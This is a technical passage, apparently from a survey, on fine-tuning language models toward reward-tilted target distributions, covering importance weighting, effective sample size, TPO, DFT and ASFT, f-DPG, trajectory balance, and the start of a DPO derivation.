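This would be proportional to Z(x_i) if the answers were a uniform sample of all possible texts, which Du and colleagues assume. Real batches are far from uniform. Suppose an answer has a base log-probability of −50 given its own prompt, and every other answer in the batch has one of −200 given that prompt. Another answer's r/β would have to be 150 higher to contribute as much to the sum. The answer's own term therefore dominates, and its weight is approximately

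exp(r_i/β) / [exp(r_i/β)·π0(y_i|x_i)/B] = B/π0(y_i|x_i)

The reward cancels, so the formula, taken literally, gives the largest weights to the answers with the lowest base probability, regardless of their quality. The effect would be weaker in code that averages log-probabilities over tokens.

Du and colleagues support their batch estimate of Z(x) by showing that its variance falls as the batch grows from 2 to 8, but a low-variance estimate can still be biased. When they instead estimated Z(x) from dedicated base-model samples for each prompt, the average benchmark score hardly changed (68.32, against 68.42 for the batch estimate). This suggests that those benchmarks are not a sensitive test of the normalisation.

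### Effective sample size

Even with the exact Z(x), uneven weights waste samples. If one answer in a batch of 100 has nearly all the weight, the batch carries little more information than that one answer. The effective sample size measures this loss:

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The effective sample size (ESS) equals the number of samples n when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. For large n, ESS/n tends to E_π0[w]²/E_π0[w²]. Squaring the weight w = exp(r/β) is the same as halving β, so this limit equals Z(β)²/Z(β/2). In the three-output example, Z is 1.71 at β = 1 and 6.94 at β = 0.5, so the limit at β = 1 is 1.71²/6.94, or about 0.42.

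| β | Effective samples per 100 drawn | exp(KL(pβ‖π0)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 91 |

As β falls, the ratio approaches 1 per cent, the base probability of C, because draws of C eventually carry almost all the weight. If the base model's rewards are instead normally distributed with standard deviation s, the ratio is exp(−s²/β²), which is 37 per cent when β = s, 1.8 per cent when β = s/2, and about 0.01 per cent when β = s/3.

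*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates the effective sample size (ESS) to the χ² divergence, which averages the squared ratio of the target to the proposal. Importance sampling is accurate when the number of samples n is well above n/ESS, but it often needs fewer. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that it typically needs about exp(KL(target||proposal)) samples, the last column of the table.

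To state their result, let ρ = pβ/π0 be the exact weight and L = KL(pβ||π0), which is the average of log ρ under the target. With n = exp(L + t) samples, for t ≥ 0, the expected error in estimating the average of a quantity f is at most

‖f‖·(e^(−t/4) + 2·√P(log ρ > L + t/2))

where ‖f‖ is the root-mean-square size of f and P is the probability, both under the target. With only exp(L − t) samples, the average weight, which should be 1, is likely to be much too low, provided that t is large compared with the usual variation in log ρ. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a similar result for weights normalised to add up to one.

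The threshold is therefore sharp only when log ρ varies little. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) also notes that these theorems are more precise than the threshold in the original abstract. In the three-output example at β = 0.5, exp(L) is about 9, but nine draws have less than a 9 per cent chance of including C. The standard deviation of log ρ under the target is about 2.3, so the sample size ranges from about 1 to nearly 90 within one standard deviation of L.

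The exponential is a serious obstacle for long outputs because KL adds up over tokens. If tilting adds an average of 0.05 per token over 400 tokens, KL is 20 and exp(20) is about 485 million. However, the theorem is about estimating averages for one fixed distribution, and a network that generalises across prompts may need far fewer samples per prompt.

The effective sample size measured on a batch can be far too high if the batch is missing an output with a large weight. At β = 0.5, a batch of 50 draws without C would typically have a measured effective sample size of about 50 per cent, although the true ratio is 3 per cent. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that variance estimated from the same samples has this flaw in general. They suggest checking the largest weight's average share of the total instead, but also give a counterexample to this test, in which the target puts half its probability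 on one of many outputs that are equally likely under the sampling distribution. Until that output appears in the sample, all the sampled weights are equal.

### Making the weights more even

Clipping limits the weight exp(r/β) to at most c, which is the same as capping the reward at β·log c. In the three-output example at β = 0.5, setting c = 20 raises the effective sample size from 3 to 46 per cent. It does so by changing the target to one that favours high-reward outputs much less, and C's target probability falls from 58 to 6 per cent.

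Standardising rewards means subtracting a prompt's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. The subtraction doesn't change the target, but the division makes β proportional to the spread of that prompt's rewards. Kaddour gives the example of rewards (1, 0, −1) and (100, 0, −100), which rank three answers identically but would produce very different tilts at the same β without standardisation. But with standardisation, a prompt whose rewards differ only by noise gets as strong a tilt as one whose answers differ in quality.

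Sampling from the current model helps because the required weight becomes π0·exp(r/β)/(Z(x)·πθ), which approaches 1 for every output as the model approaches the target. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) argues that weighted fine-tuning on positive examples keeps a model near the distribution they came from, which limits progress between rounds of sampling. If an implementation samples from the new model but omits the factor π0/πθ, each round reweights the model's distribution by exp(r/β) again, so two perfectly fitted rounds at β = 1 would produce the target for β = 0.5.

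That repeated tilt can be useful if the training schedule accounts for it. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) describes tempering, the general idea, as an alternative to drawing more samples. *Discrete Tilt Matching* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to masked diffusion language models, which start with fully masked text and fill in tokens in any order. A vast number of orders can produce the same text, so computing its exact probability is impractical. Discrete Tilt Matching avoids this computation because it needs only a weighted cross-entropy on individual masked tokens.

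With a = 1/β, each round of the method samples from a model already tilted to level a, weights each sample by exp(h·r) for a small step h, and fits the next model to level a + h. In the three-output example, four steps of h = 0.5 lead from the base model to the β = 0.5 target. If each fit is exact, the effective sample sizes are 89, 81, 73 and 73 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for one large step. C's probability rises from 1 per cent to 4, 12, 31 and then 58 per cent, so each round supplies more examples of it. However, the first round samples from the base model, and 100 draws from it will include no examples of C 37 per cent of the time. Fitting errors also carry over into later targets.

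Chen and colleagues reduce the noise further by changing what each masked token is trained to predict. The plain loss puts weight exp(h·r) on the token that appeared in the sample. Their version puts weight 1 on the current model's whole predicted distribution and exp(h·r) − 1 on the sampled token. The two targets have the same average because sampled tokens follow the current model's predictions, but the second has little randomness when h·r is small. They prove that this change does not increase the variance of the gradient when h is small enough.

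### Target Policy Optimization

Target Policy Optimization (TPO) avoids Z(x) by normalising both the target and the model within a group of sampled answers. For each prompt, Kaddour's method draws K answers from the current model, freezes a copy of that model, and standardises the rewards into scores u_i. The model's probabilities within the group are

p_i = πθ(y_i|x) / Σ_j πθ(y_j|x)

and the target is

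q_i = p_i(old)·exp(u_i) / Σ_j p_j(old)·exp(u_j)

where p_i(old) comes from the frozen copy. Training minimises the cross-entropy −Σ q_i·log p_i with q held fixed.

Write ℓ_i for log πθ(y_i|x). Then log p_i = ℓ_i − log Σ_j exp(ℓ_j), and because the q_i add up to one, the derivative of the loss with respect to ℓ_i is

p_i − q_i

This is zero for every answer exactly when the group probabilities match the target.

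Suppose a group contains A, B and C once each, with old probabilities of 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01. Their standardised rewards are −1.07, −0.27 and 1.34, which give a target of 0.47, 0.46 and 0.08. A TPO gradient step therefore lowers A's log-probability and raises those of B and C. A basic policy gradient that uses the same scores as its rewards would lower B's log-probability too, because B's reward is below the group average. TPO's coefficients shrink to zero as the model reaches the group target. The policy gradient's coefficients are the scores u_i, which stay the same however far the model has moved, so repeated steps on the same group can overshoot unless clipping or a small learning rate prevents it.

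Normalising within the group also removes the small-group bias described earlier. If u_i were r(x,y_i)/β, the tilt of the frozen model would minimise the loss for every group, even with K = 2, because each group constrains only the ratios between its own answers. Standardising the rewards loses this property. With K = 2, any two unequal rewards become the same pair of scores. If answers A, B and C have decreasing rewards, minimising the loss on each pair therefore requires multiplying the odds of A over B, B over C, and A over C by the same factor. No distribution can satisfy all three, because the factor for A over C must be the product of the other two.

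Kaddour also calculates how strongly different methods update the model on easy and hard prompts when one of ten options is correct and the current model gives it probability p. The exact updates all point in the same direction but differ in size. The multiplier is p for the plain policy gradient, √(p/(1 − p)) for GRPO and about 27p/(1 + 27p) for TPO. At p = 0.1 these are 0.10, 0.33 and 0.73, consistent with TPO's advantage under sparse rewards in Kaddour's experiments. On very hard prompts, where p is below about 0.0015, GRPO's multiplier exceeds TPO's.

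### Filtered fine-tuning as a lower bound on reward

Weighted likelihood also has a derivation that starts from expected reward and names no target distribution. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, build it on earlier work in reward-weighted regression. Let R(y) be a non-negative reward and π_ref the distribution that produced the data. If π_ref covers everything the model can produce,

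E_πθ[R] = E_ref[(πθ/π_ref)·R]

For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. Applying this to the ratio gives

E_πθ[R] ≥ E_ref[R·(1 + log πθ − log π_ref)] = E_ref[R·log πθ] + constant

When R is a yes-or-no check, the remaining term is proportional to the average log-probability of the accepted examples. Fine-tuning on filtered data therefore maximises a lower bound on the success rate.

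The weight here is R rather than exp(r/β), so the best-fitting distribution is proportional to π_ref·R, as *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* notes. If the samples come from the base model and A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 3, their target probabilities are 0, 0.91 and 0.09. Adding 1 to every reward changes these to 0.52, 0.45 and 0.03, whereas the target under an exponential weight would stay the same.

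The bound is exact when πθ equals π_ref and becomes looser as the model moves away from π_ref. Suppose the base model produced the data and passes the check 10 per cent of the time. The target of filtered fine-tuning is the filtered model, whose success rate is 1. When πθ is that model, πθ/π_ref is 10 for every correct output, so the bound is only 0.1·(1 + log 10) ≈ 0.33.

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by introducing another distribution q:

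E_πθ[R] = E_ref[(q/π_ref)·(πθ/q)·R] ≥ E_ref[(q/π_ref)·R·(1 + log(πθ/q))]

If q is a frozen copy of the current model, the bound is exact at the current parameters. Its gradient there is E_ref[(πθ/π_ref)·R·∇log πθ], which is the policy gradient written with importance weights. Qin and Springenberg's method, importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning (iw-SFT), therefore multiplies the log-likelihood of each accepted example by πθ/π_ref. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which uses iw-SFT as a baseline, reports that the original method clipped these weights to between 0.2 and 1.8. Qin and Springenberg report 66.7 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, and better results than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

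A tighter bound on expected reward is not necessarily a better objective for distribution matching. Only the filtered model maximizes the loose bound, but any model that is always correct maximizes expected reward. Tightening the bound therefore removes the filtered model's advantage over other models that are always correct, except where clipping preserves some of it.

### Dynamic and anchored fine-tuning

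*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies the loss on each token by the model's current probability for that token, treated as a constant when computing the gradient. Since πθ·∇log πθ = ∇πθ, DFT maximises the reference tokens' probabilities instead of their log-probabilities. DFT raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five mathematics benchmarks from 15.9 to 31.6 per cent, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 18.0 per cent.

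The DFT paper's explanation is less convincing than its results. It rewrites the supervised gradient as an average over the model's own samples, in which a reference answer y* has weight 1/πθ(y*), and attributes excessively large gradients to this factor. But the model samples y* with probability πθ(y*), which cancels the factor exactly. Supervised training never draws those samples, and its gradient with respect to each raw token score stays between −1 and 1. DFT gives less weight to unlikely tokens, so a token with probability 0.01 gets a hundredth of its usual weight.

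This changes the target. If the training data continue a text with token S 60 per cent of the time and token T 40 per cent, ordinary fine-tuning fits those proportions. DFT instead maximises 0.6·πθ(S) + 0.4·πθ(T), which is greatest when the model always outputs S.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) interprets DFT as the lower bound with q proportional to the accepted-data distribution times πθ. It claims that this bound is strictly tighter than the ordinary one whenever the model gives unequal probabilities to the training examples. The proof fails because it drops terms containing log q, which differ between the two bounds. When the model still equals π_ref, the ordinary bound is exact, so no bound can be tighter.

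Their diagnosis of instability doesn't depend on that theorem. Examples that are already likely get larger weights, and training makes them even more likely, so the weight concentrates on fewer examples and the effective sample size falls. On medical questions, they found that DFT moved far from the base model and often scored below it. Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT) adds λ·KL(π0||πθ), computed on next-token distributions, with λ = 0.05 in the main experiments. The table gives average accuracy in per cent after training on 10,000 examples.

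| Method | LLaMA-2-7B, medical | Qwen2.5-7B, medical | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.4 | 65.3 | 12.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.4 | 60.0 | 16.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with KL | 31.0 | 60.8 | 16.8 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 45.7 | 27.8 |
| ASFT | 42.0 | 65.9 | 28.8 |

The anchor helps most on the medical tasks. In mathematics it adds little to DFT, and with 30,000 examples DFT alone scored slightly higher (27.7 against 27.2). Adding a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning barely helped, so the gains come from combining it with DFT's weights. The paper reports DFT's score as 29.2 in one comparison and 26.0 in another, for what appears to be the same LLaMA experiment, so small differences are weak evidence.

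For a single token, the ASFT objective has the same form as J_fwd from the previous section, with λ in place of β and the token's frequency in the data as its reward. In the example with S and T, if the base model gives each a probability of one half, the optimum at λ = 0.05 is about 89 per cent S. The anchor keeps the model from collapsing entirely onto S but doesn't restore the 60–40 split in the data.

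The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes applying the ASFT loss, with a coefficient of 0.1, to a 744-billion-parameter model. Its penalty is u − 1 − log u, where u = π0/πθ, and it is evaluated only at the tokens in the training data. The average of this expression is the reverse KL divergence when the tokens are sampled from πθ. On tokens from a dataset, it generally estimates neither forward nor reverse KL, though it still penalises any change in those tokens' probabilities.

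## Theory: relaxed constraints, chosen divergences and log-ratio losses

Weighted likelihood requires a reward for every output. If the goal is instead a set of averages, such as half of all generated biographies being about women, the reward α·h is unknown until someone solves for α. Smith and colleagues propose two losses for "calibrating generative models" (CGM): CGM-relax, which doesn't require α, and CGM-reward, which estimates α before training.

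### The relax loss

The relax loss replaces the requirement E[h] = h* with a penalty:

L(θ) = ‖E_πθ[h] − h*‖² + λ·KL(πθ||π0)

The first term adds up the squared errors in all the statistics. The positive number λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model.

Estimating the squared error from samples biases it upward. Suppose a model already produces a class 80 per cent of the time, as desired. In batches of 10 outputs, the class's share still varies around 0.8, so the squared error averages 0.8·0.2/10 = 0.016 instead of zero. This excess is smaller for models whose outputs vary less, so with batches of 10 and no KL term, the minimum would shift from 80 to 83 per cent.

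Smith and colleagues subtract an estimate of the excess. For n outputs with statistics h_1, …, h_n and mean h̄, their estimator is

‖h̄ − h*‖² − Σ_i ‖h_i − h̄‖² / (n(n − 1))

This equals the average of (h_i − h*)·(h_j − h*) over all pairs of different outputs. The two outputs in a pair are independent, so the expected value of each product is ‖E_πθ[h] − h*‖². The estimate from a single batch can be negative, but it is correct on average.

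The gradient needs a correction too, because θ also affects which outputs appear in the batch. Smith and colleagues multiply each output's error by πθ/πθ', where θ' is a frozen copy of θ. This ratio equals 1, but its gradient is ∇log πθ. The expected gradient is then

∇L = E_πθ[(2·(E_πθ[h] − h*)·h(y) + λ·log(πθ(y)/π0(y)))·∇log πθ(y)]

Divided by λ, this is the gradient of the reverse KL to a tilt with

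α = (2/λ)·(h* − E_πθ[h])

where α stays fixed during the gradient step. The relax loss therefore behaves like KL-regularised reinforcement learning with a reward that changes as the model's averages change.

Its optimum is also a tilt. All distributions with the same average h have the same penalty, so the best one is the closest to the base model, which is a tilt by the maximum-entropy theorem. Smith and colleagues prove that exactly one α satisfies the equation above when the average is taken under the tilt itself. The remaining error, h* − E[h], equals λ·α/2. As λ shrinks, α approaches the exact solution α*, so the error shrinks in proportion to λ.

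In the earlier example of raising a class from 0.5 to 0.8, the optimal class probability p solves

2(p − 0.8) + λ·log(p/(1 − p)) = 0

| λ | Class probability at the optimum | α at the start of training | α at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.599 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.746 | 6 | 1.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.793 | 60 | 1.34 |

The exact solution has α = log 4 ≈ 1.39. A small λ gives an accurate optimum, but it makes the target tilt far more extreme in early updates than at the end, and it magnifies sampling error. With 100 outputs per batch, the class share has a standard error of 0.04 near the target, which becomes an error of 8 in α when λ is 0.01. The right λ also depends on the units of h, since multiplying every statistic by 10 multiplies the penalty by 100. Smith and colleagues choose λ by trying values on a logarithmic grid.

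The proportional error rate holds when h* is in the interior of the achievable averages and no statistic is redundant. On the boundary, no finite α meets the target, but the relax loss still has an optimum. For example, if the desired class probability is 1 instead of 0.8, the optimum at λ = 0.01 has a class probability of 0.980. Smith and colleagues give a weaker bound for such cases, with an error of at most √(λ·KL(Q||π0)), where Q is the distribution closest to the base model among those that meet the target.

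The loss can also be used with impossible targets, such as the earlier request for 30 per cent women and 40 per cent women scientists. As λ goes to zero, the optimum approaches the smallest achievable squared error, which in this example occurs at 35 per cent women, all of them scientists. That result may not be what anyone wanted, so a large remaining penalty is worth investigating before lowering λ further.

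### The reward loss

CGM-reward estimates α from N samples of the base model and then leaves it fixed. It replaces the unknown partition function in the dual problem with a sample average:

maximise α·h* − log((1/N)·Σ_i exp(α·h(y_i)))

A unique solution exists under two conditions. First, h* must lie strictly inside the region that weighted averages of the sampled statistics can reach. Second, the covariance matrix of the sampled statistics must have full rank, which rules out redundant statistics.

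For a single class, the only new requirement is that the sample contain both members and non-members. If the class makes up a share ȳ of the sample, the estimate is

α̂ = logit(h*) − logit(ȳ)

The estimate's variance is approximately 1/(N·A(1 − A)) for large N, where A is the class's base probability. With A = 0.5 and N = 100, the standard error is 0.2, and an error of that size would shift the target class share from 80 per cent to 77 or 83 per cent. With A = 0.001 and N = 1,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that the sample contains no members of the class, in which case no estimate exists.

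Having many constraints makes the first condition much harder to meet. Suppose an output has 100 independent yes-or-no features, each with base probability 0.5 and desired probability 0.8. A weighted average of sampled outputs can reach the desired average of 80 features only if at least one output has 80 or more. Each sample has about a 6 in 10 billion chance of doing so. The relax loss avoids this problem because its gradient uses the current averages and doesn't require a sample that already resembles the target.

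With α̂ in hand, the reward loss is the reverse KL to the estimated tilt:

KL(πθ||p_α̂) = KL(πθ||π0) − E_πθ[α̂·h] + constant

This is the sign-reversed objective of KL-regularised reinforcement learning with reward α̂·h and β = 1. Its gradient is the expected value of ∇log πθ times the coefficient log(πθ/π0) − α̂·h. To reduce noise, Smith and colleagues take each output's coefficient and subtract the average coefficient of the other outputs in the batch. The outputs are independent, so this does not change the expected gradient.

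Minimising the relax loss leaves the model's averages slightly off h* at any positive λ, even with unlimited data. The reward loss has no such bias when α̂ is exact, but training doesn't correct an inaccurate α̂. The reward loss also doesn't measure the model's averages, so a network that can't represent the tilt may miss h* without the penalty that the relax loss would apply.

### Constraints for each prompt

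An overall average can hide large differences between prompts. Stories about professions could have equal numbers of men and women overall while every lawyer is a man and every nurse is a woman. To prevent this, Smith and colleagues impose a separate constraint for each profession and add up the losses. They train one model on all the constraints together, using batches with 64 stories for each of eight professions.

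Sampling several outputs per prompt is essential. The bias-corrected relax estimator needs at least two outputs from the same prompt, because a product of errors from different prompts would not estimate either prompt's squared error. The reward loss needs a separate α̂ for every prompt, which is practical for eight professions but computationally demanding for many prompts that each appear once.

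### Distributional policy gradients and f-DPG

The reward loss uses reverse KL partly because that avoids computing Z. Khalifa and colleagues instead minimise forward KL to the same kind of target, using distributional policy gradients (DPG), an algorithm from Parshakova and co-authors (2019). DPG draws outputs from a proposal distribution q and estimates

∇KL(p||πθ) = −E_q[(p(y)/q(y))·∇log πθ(y)]

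Khalifa and colleagues start with the base model as the proposal q. During training, they estimate the forward KL from the target to both q and the current model πθ, and replace q with πθ only when πθ is closer to the target. This lets q improve without following every bad update. They leave out Z because it only rescales the gradient.

Go and colleagues generalise DPG to a whole family of divergences and call the result f-DPG. An f-divergence starts from a convex function f with f(1) = 0, called its generator:

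D_f(πθ||p) = E_p[f(πθ(y)/p(y))]

Jensen's inequality makes this at least f(1) = 0. If f is strictly convex at 1, the divergence is zero only when the distributions match. The gradient takes two steps:

∇D_f = Σ p·f'(πθ/p)·∇πθ/p = Σ f'(πθ/p)·∇πθ

= E_πθ[f'(πθ/p)·∇log πθ]

The last step uses ∇πθ = πθ·∇log πθ. This short version assumes the target gives every output nonzero probability. Go and colleagues also prove the result for targets that exclude some outputs, provided the model can produce the same set of outputs for every θ, as standard language models can.

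Minimising the divergence is therefore like a policy gradient with −f'(πθ/p) in place of the reward. Go and colleagues call this quantity a pseudo-reward because it depends on the current model as well as the output. The ratio u = p/πθ exceeds 1 for outputs the model produces too rarely. The table subtracts a constant from the first two pseudo-rewards so that they are zero at u = 1. This doesn't affect the expected gradient. The last three columns give the pseudo-rewards for the three outputs when the base model starts training toward the three-output target at β = 0.5, where u is 0.14, 1.06 and 58.

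| Divergence | Generator f(t) | Pseudo-reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log t | u − 1 | −0.86 | 0.06 | 57.1 |
| Reverse KL | t·log t | log u | −1.94 | 0.06 | 4.06 |
| Total variation | half the distance from t to 1 | 0.5 if u > 1, −0.5 if u < 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | t·log(2t/(t + 1)) + log(2/(t + 1)) | log((1 + u)/2) | −0.56 | 0.03 | 3.39 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence in this form adds the KL divergences from the model and from the target to the midpoint between them.

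Under forward KL, C's pseudo-reward is very large, but most small batches contain no C, so the updates vary widely. The pseudo-reward's standard deviation is 5.8 under forward KL and 1.1 under reverse KL. Sampling noise can therefore make forward KL a poor objective to optimise even when it is the quantity of interest.

Reverse KL, by contrast, reacts most strongly to outputs that the model produces far more often than the target does, because its pseudo-reward, log u, goes to minus infinity as u approaches zero. The pseudo-rewards for forward KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon go no lower than −1, −0.5 and −0.69, respectively. If the target is the filtered model, incorrect outputs have u = 0, so reverse KL is unusable, while the other three divergences still give finite updates. Jensen–Shannon's pseudo-reward is bounded for overproduced outputs and grows only logarithmically for underproduced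 ones, which is why Go and colleagues recommend it as a default. Total variation's pseudo-rewards stay at ±0.5 however close the model gets to the target, so its updates remain noisy at the end of training.

For a tilted target, the reverse-KL pseudo-reward is r/β − log(πθ/π0) apart from a constant, which gives the usual update of KL-regularised reinforcement learning.

### Estimating Z for each prompt

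Total variation and Jensen–Shannon need Z in order to compute u. With P for the target before normalisation, Go and colleagues use the identity

Z = E_πθ[P(y)/πθ(y)]

Each sampled output gives an unbiased estimate, and these estimates are averaged over the whole of training. The identity holds for every πθ, so old samples remain useful after the model has changed.

For tasks with prompts, Go and colleagues follow a separate 2022 paper by Korbak and co-authors on conditional language models. Each prompt has its own target and Z(x), and the loss averages the divergence over prompts. Estimating Z(x) requires several outputs for the same prompt. When the target is a filtered model, Z(x) is the base model's pass rate on that prompt, as Kruszewski and colleagues note.

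Errors in Z matter more for some divergences than for others. If the estimate is k times the true Z, f-DPG uses f'(k·πθ/p) instead of f'(πθ/p), which gives the gradient of another f-divergence, with generator f(kt)/k up to a constant. For reverse KL, the expected gradient doesn't change. For forward KL, the gradient is divided by k, so if k varies between prompts, the prompts' relative weights change. Jensen–Shannon becomes asymmetric, but the target is still its only minimum.

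Total variation is more sensitive to errors in the estimate of Z. If the estimate is twice the true value and the model gives every output at least half its target probability, every output receives a reward of −0.5 and the expected update is zero. In the three-output example, training could stop at probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 instead of reaching the target of 0.10, 0.32 and 0.58.

### α-DPG

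Kruszewski and colleagues' method, α-DPG, applies f-DPG to the α-divergences mentioned earlier, whose α is not the tilt parameter. The pseudo-reward is

(u^(1 − α) − 1)/(1 − α)

At α = 0, the pseudo-reward is u − 1, the same as for forward KL. As α approaches 1, it tends to log u, the reverse-KL pseudo-reward. At α = 0.5, it is 2(√u − 1), which corresponds to the squared Hellinger distance. For output C, where u is 58, it is 57.1 at α = 0, 13.2 at α = 0.5 and 5.0 at α = 0.9.

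Large values of u still cause noisy updates when α is small, so Kruszewski and colleagues drop the factor 1/(1 − α) and cap the result at a number c:

min(u^(1 − α) − 1, c)

With a cap of 10, for example, clipping begins at u = 11 when α is 0 and at u = 121 when α is 0.5, and it almost never occurs when the divergence is close to reverse KL.

Clipping the pseudo-reward is safer than clipping the weights exp(r/β), because clipping the weights changes the target. The capped pseudo-reward still never decreases as u increases, so it comes from a convex generator, and the cap has no effect near u = 1. The clipped loss is therefore another f-divergence with its only minimum at the target. But if the model cannot match the target, clipping may change which approximation it learns.

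Kruszewski and colleagues point out that, when the target is the filtered model, the update becomes the plain policy gradient on the checker's yes-or-no verdict as α approaches 1, the reverse-KL end of the range. Incorrect outputs have u = 0, so their rescaled pseudo-reward is −1 at every α below 1. Correct outputs have positive u, and u^(1 − α) approaches 1 for all of them in this limit.

In that limit, the preference for the base model's mix of correct answers disappears. If the model produces a correct output 100 times too rarely, that output's factor u^(1 − α) is 100 at α = 0, 10 at α = 0.5 and 1.05 at α = 0.99. The factor is 1 for a correct output that already has its target probability and 0 for an incorrect output. At α = 0.99, the incentive to restore the rare answer is therefore about a twentieth as strong as the incentive to avoid an incorrect one. The target is the same for every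 α, but near α = 1 the loss barely distinguishes it from other distributions over correct answers.

### Trajectory balance

A log-ratio loss trains the model on the equation that defines the tilt. At the target, every output satisfies

log(πθ(y|x)/π0(y|x)) = r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

Trajectory balance squares the gap between the two sides:

L = E[(log Z(x) + log(πθ(y|x)/π0(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β)²]

The loss comes from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), models trained to sample objects in proportion to a reward. If Z is exact and the training outputs come from a distribution that covers everything the target can produce, the loss is zero only when the model equals the tilt. These training outputs can come from the current model, an older version of it, or a dataset, and they need no importance weights.

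When the outputs come from the current model, trajectory balance is closely related to the reverse KL. The expression inside the square is log(πθ/pβ). Treating the sampled outputs as fixed when differentiating, the expected gradient is

2·E_πθ[log(πθ/pβ)·∇log πθ] = 2·∇KL(πθ||pβ)

The expected update therefore has the same direction as in KL-regularised reinforcement learning.

An error in log Z(x) cannot change the expected update on fresh samples, because a constant times ∇log πθ averages to zero, but it does add noise. With samples from elsewhere, it changes the optimum too. If the three-output model trains at β = 0.5 on base-model samples and log Z is 0.5 too high, the probabilities that minimise the loss are 0.06, 0.20 and 0.74 instead of 0.10, 0.32 and 0.58. The gaps can't all be zero at once, and most of the error falls on C because it appears in only 1 per cent of the samples.

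### Learning log Z, or estimating it

FlowRL, a 2025 method for reasoning models, trains a small network to predict log Z(x) from the prompt. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a three-layer network that takes the language model's final hidden state for the prompt as input. The small network trains on the same squared loss as the language model.

For a fixed language model, the prediction that minimises the loss is the average of r/β − log(πθ/π0) over the training outputs. On the model's own samples, the KL identity from the earlier section gives

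E_πθ[r/β − log(πθ/π0)] = log Z(x) − KL(πθ||pβ)

So even a perfectly trained network would underestimate log Z until the model reaches its target. At the start of training in the three-output example, it would predict 0.66 instead of 1.94. The error is harmless on fresh samples, where log Z acts only as a baseline. That role may also explain why Liu and colleagues could replace FlowRL's predictions with random numbers without lowering accuracy.

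They object more strongly to the instability. The language model is already extensively pretrained, but the network for log Z starts from random parameters and has only a few hundred updates to learn. An error δ in its output adds δ·∇log πθ to each sampled gradient. These terms average to zero, but when δ is large they can outweigh the reward in any one batch.

GFlowRL removes the network and averages r/β − log(πθ/π0) over the outputs it has just sampled for the prompt. Liu and colleagues present this average as an estimate of log Z, but by the identity above it estimates log Z minus the remaining divergence. In effect, the method subtracts the group's mean, much as GRPO does with rewards. They prove that a model is the tilt if it has zero loss and is consistent with its own estimate of log Z, but they state that training isn't guaranteed to reach such a model.

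That result excludes a step that GFlowRL uses in practice, which is to divide log(πθ/π0) by the answer's length. Zero loss then requires

log(πθ(y|x)/π0(y|x)) = |y|·(r(x,y)/β − c(x))

where |y| is the number of tokens and c(x) is a constant for the prompt. Liu and colleagues call the approximation mild when answers have similar lengths. But if every answer has 1,000 tokens, this is the tilt at β/1000, a far stronger one than the stated β suggests. If lengths vary and rewards are right-or-wrong, longer correct answers gain more probability than shorter ones, so the target no longer preserves the base model's ratios among correct answers.

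GFlowRL also clips the gap to between −ε_low and ε_high before squaring it, with ε_low smaller than ε_high. Undersampled correct answers have negative gaps, which the clip limits more tightly, so it appears to leave less room for raising their probability. Liu and colleagues say it leaves more room.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DISA*, estimate log Z before training instead. Z depends only on the base model, the reward and β, so it stays the same while the model learns. Their method draws N answers from a proposal distribution p_T and computes

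Ẑ(x) = (1/N)·Σ_i (π0(y_i|x)/p_T(y_i|x))·exp(r(x,y_i)/β)

In the main experiments, N is 8 and p_T is a much larger language model, because the base model seldom solves the harder problems. A small network learns to predict log Ẑ(x) from the prompt, and its predictions then stay fixed during training. They can therefore be checked against held-out estimates, which FlowRL's joint training does not allow.

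The estimate of Z is unbiased, but eight samples may be far too few for long answers. Suppose the larger model gives the tokens it samples log-probabilities averaging 0.1 higher than the base model's. Over 1,000 tokens, π0/p_T is then typically around e^−100. Wang and colleagues multiply the reward by 15, which corresponds to β = 1/15 here, so even if all eight answers were correct, log Ẑ would be near −85, whereas the true log Z cannot be negative when rewards are 0 or 1. The estimate is unbiased only because extremely rare samples have huge weights, and the same problem limits reward-weighted likelihood.

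Wang and colleagues prove three results about errors in Z. With exact Z, the tilt is the global minimum of the loss. If the error depends only on the prompt, the expected gradient on fresh samples is still zero at the tilt, though the tilt need not minimise the loss. If the root-mean-square error in log Z is σ, the loss changes by at most σ² + 2σ√L, where L is the loss with exact Z. This bound is informative only when σ is small.

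Comparing outputs for the same prompt removes log Z without estimating it. For two outputs, the difference between their gaps is

log(πθ(y1)/π0(y1)) − log(πθ(y2)/π0(y2)) − (r(y1) − r(y2))/β

The loss can be the square of this difference or, equivalently, the variance of the gaps within a group. The tilt has zero loss whichever distribution the outputs came from. DPO uses the same cancellation when the data contain preferences instead of numerical rewards.

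### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues start by solving the definition of the tilt for the reward:

r(x,y) = β·log(pβ(y|x)/π0(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

They then assume the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which people prefer y1 to y2 with probability

P(y1 preferred) = σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

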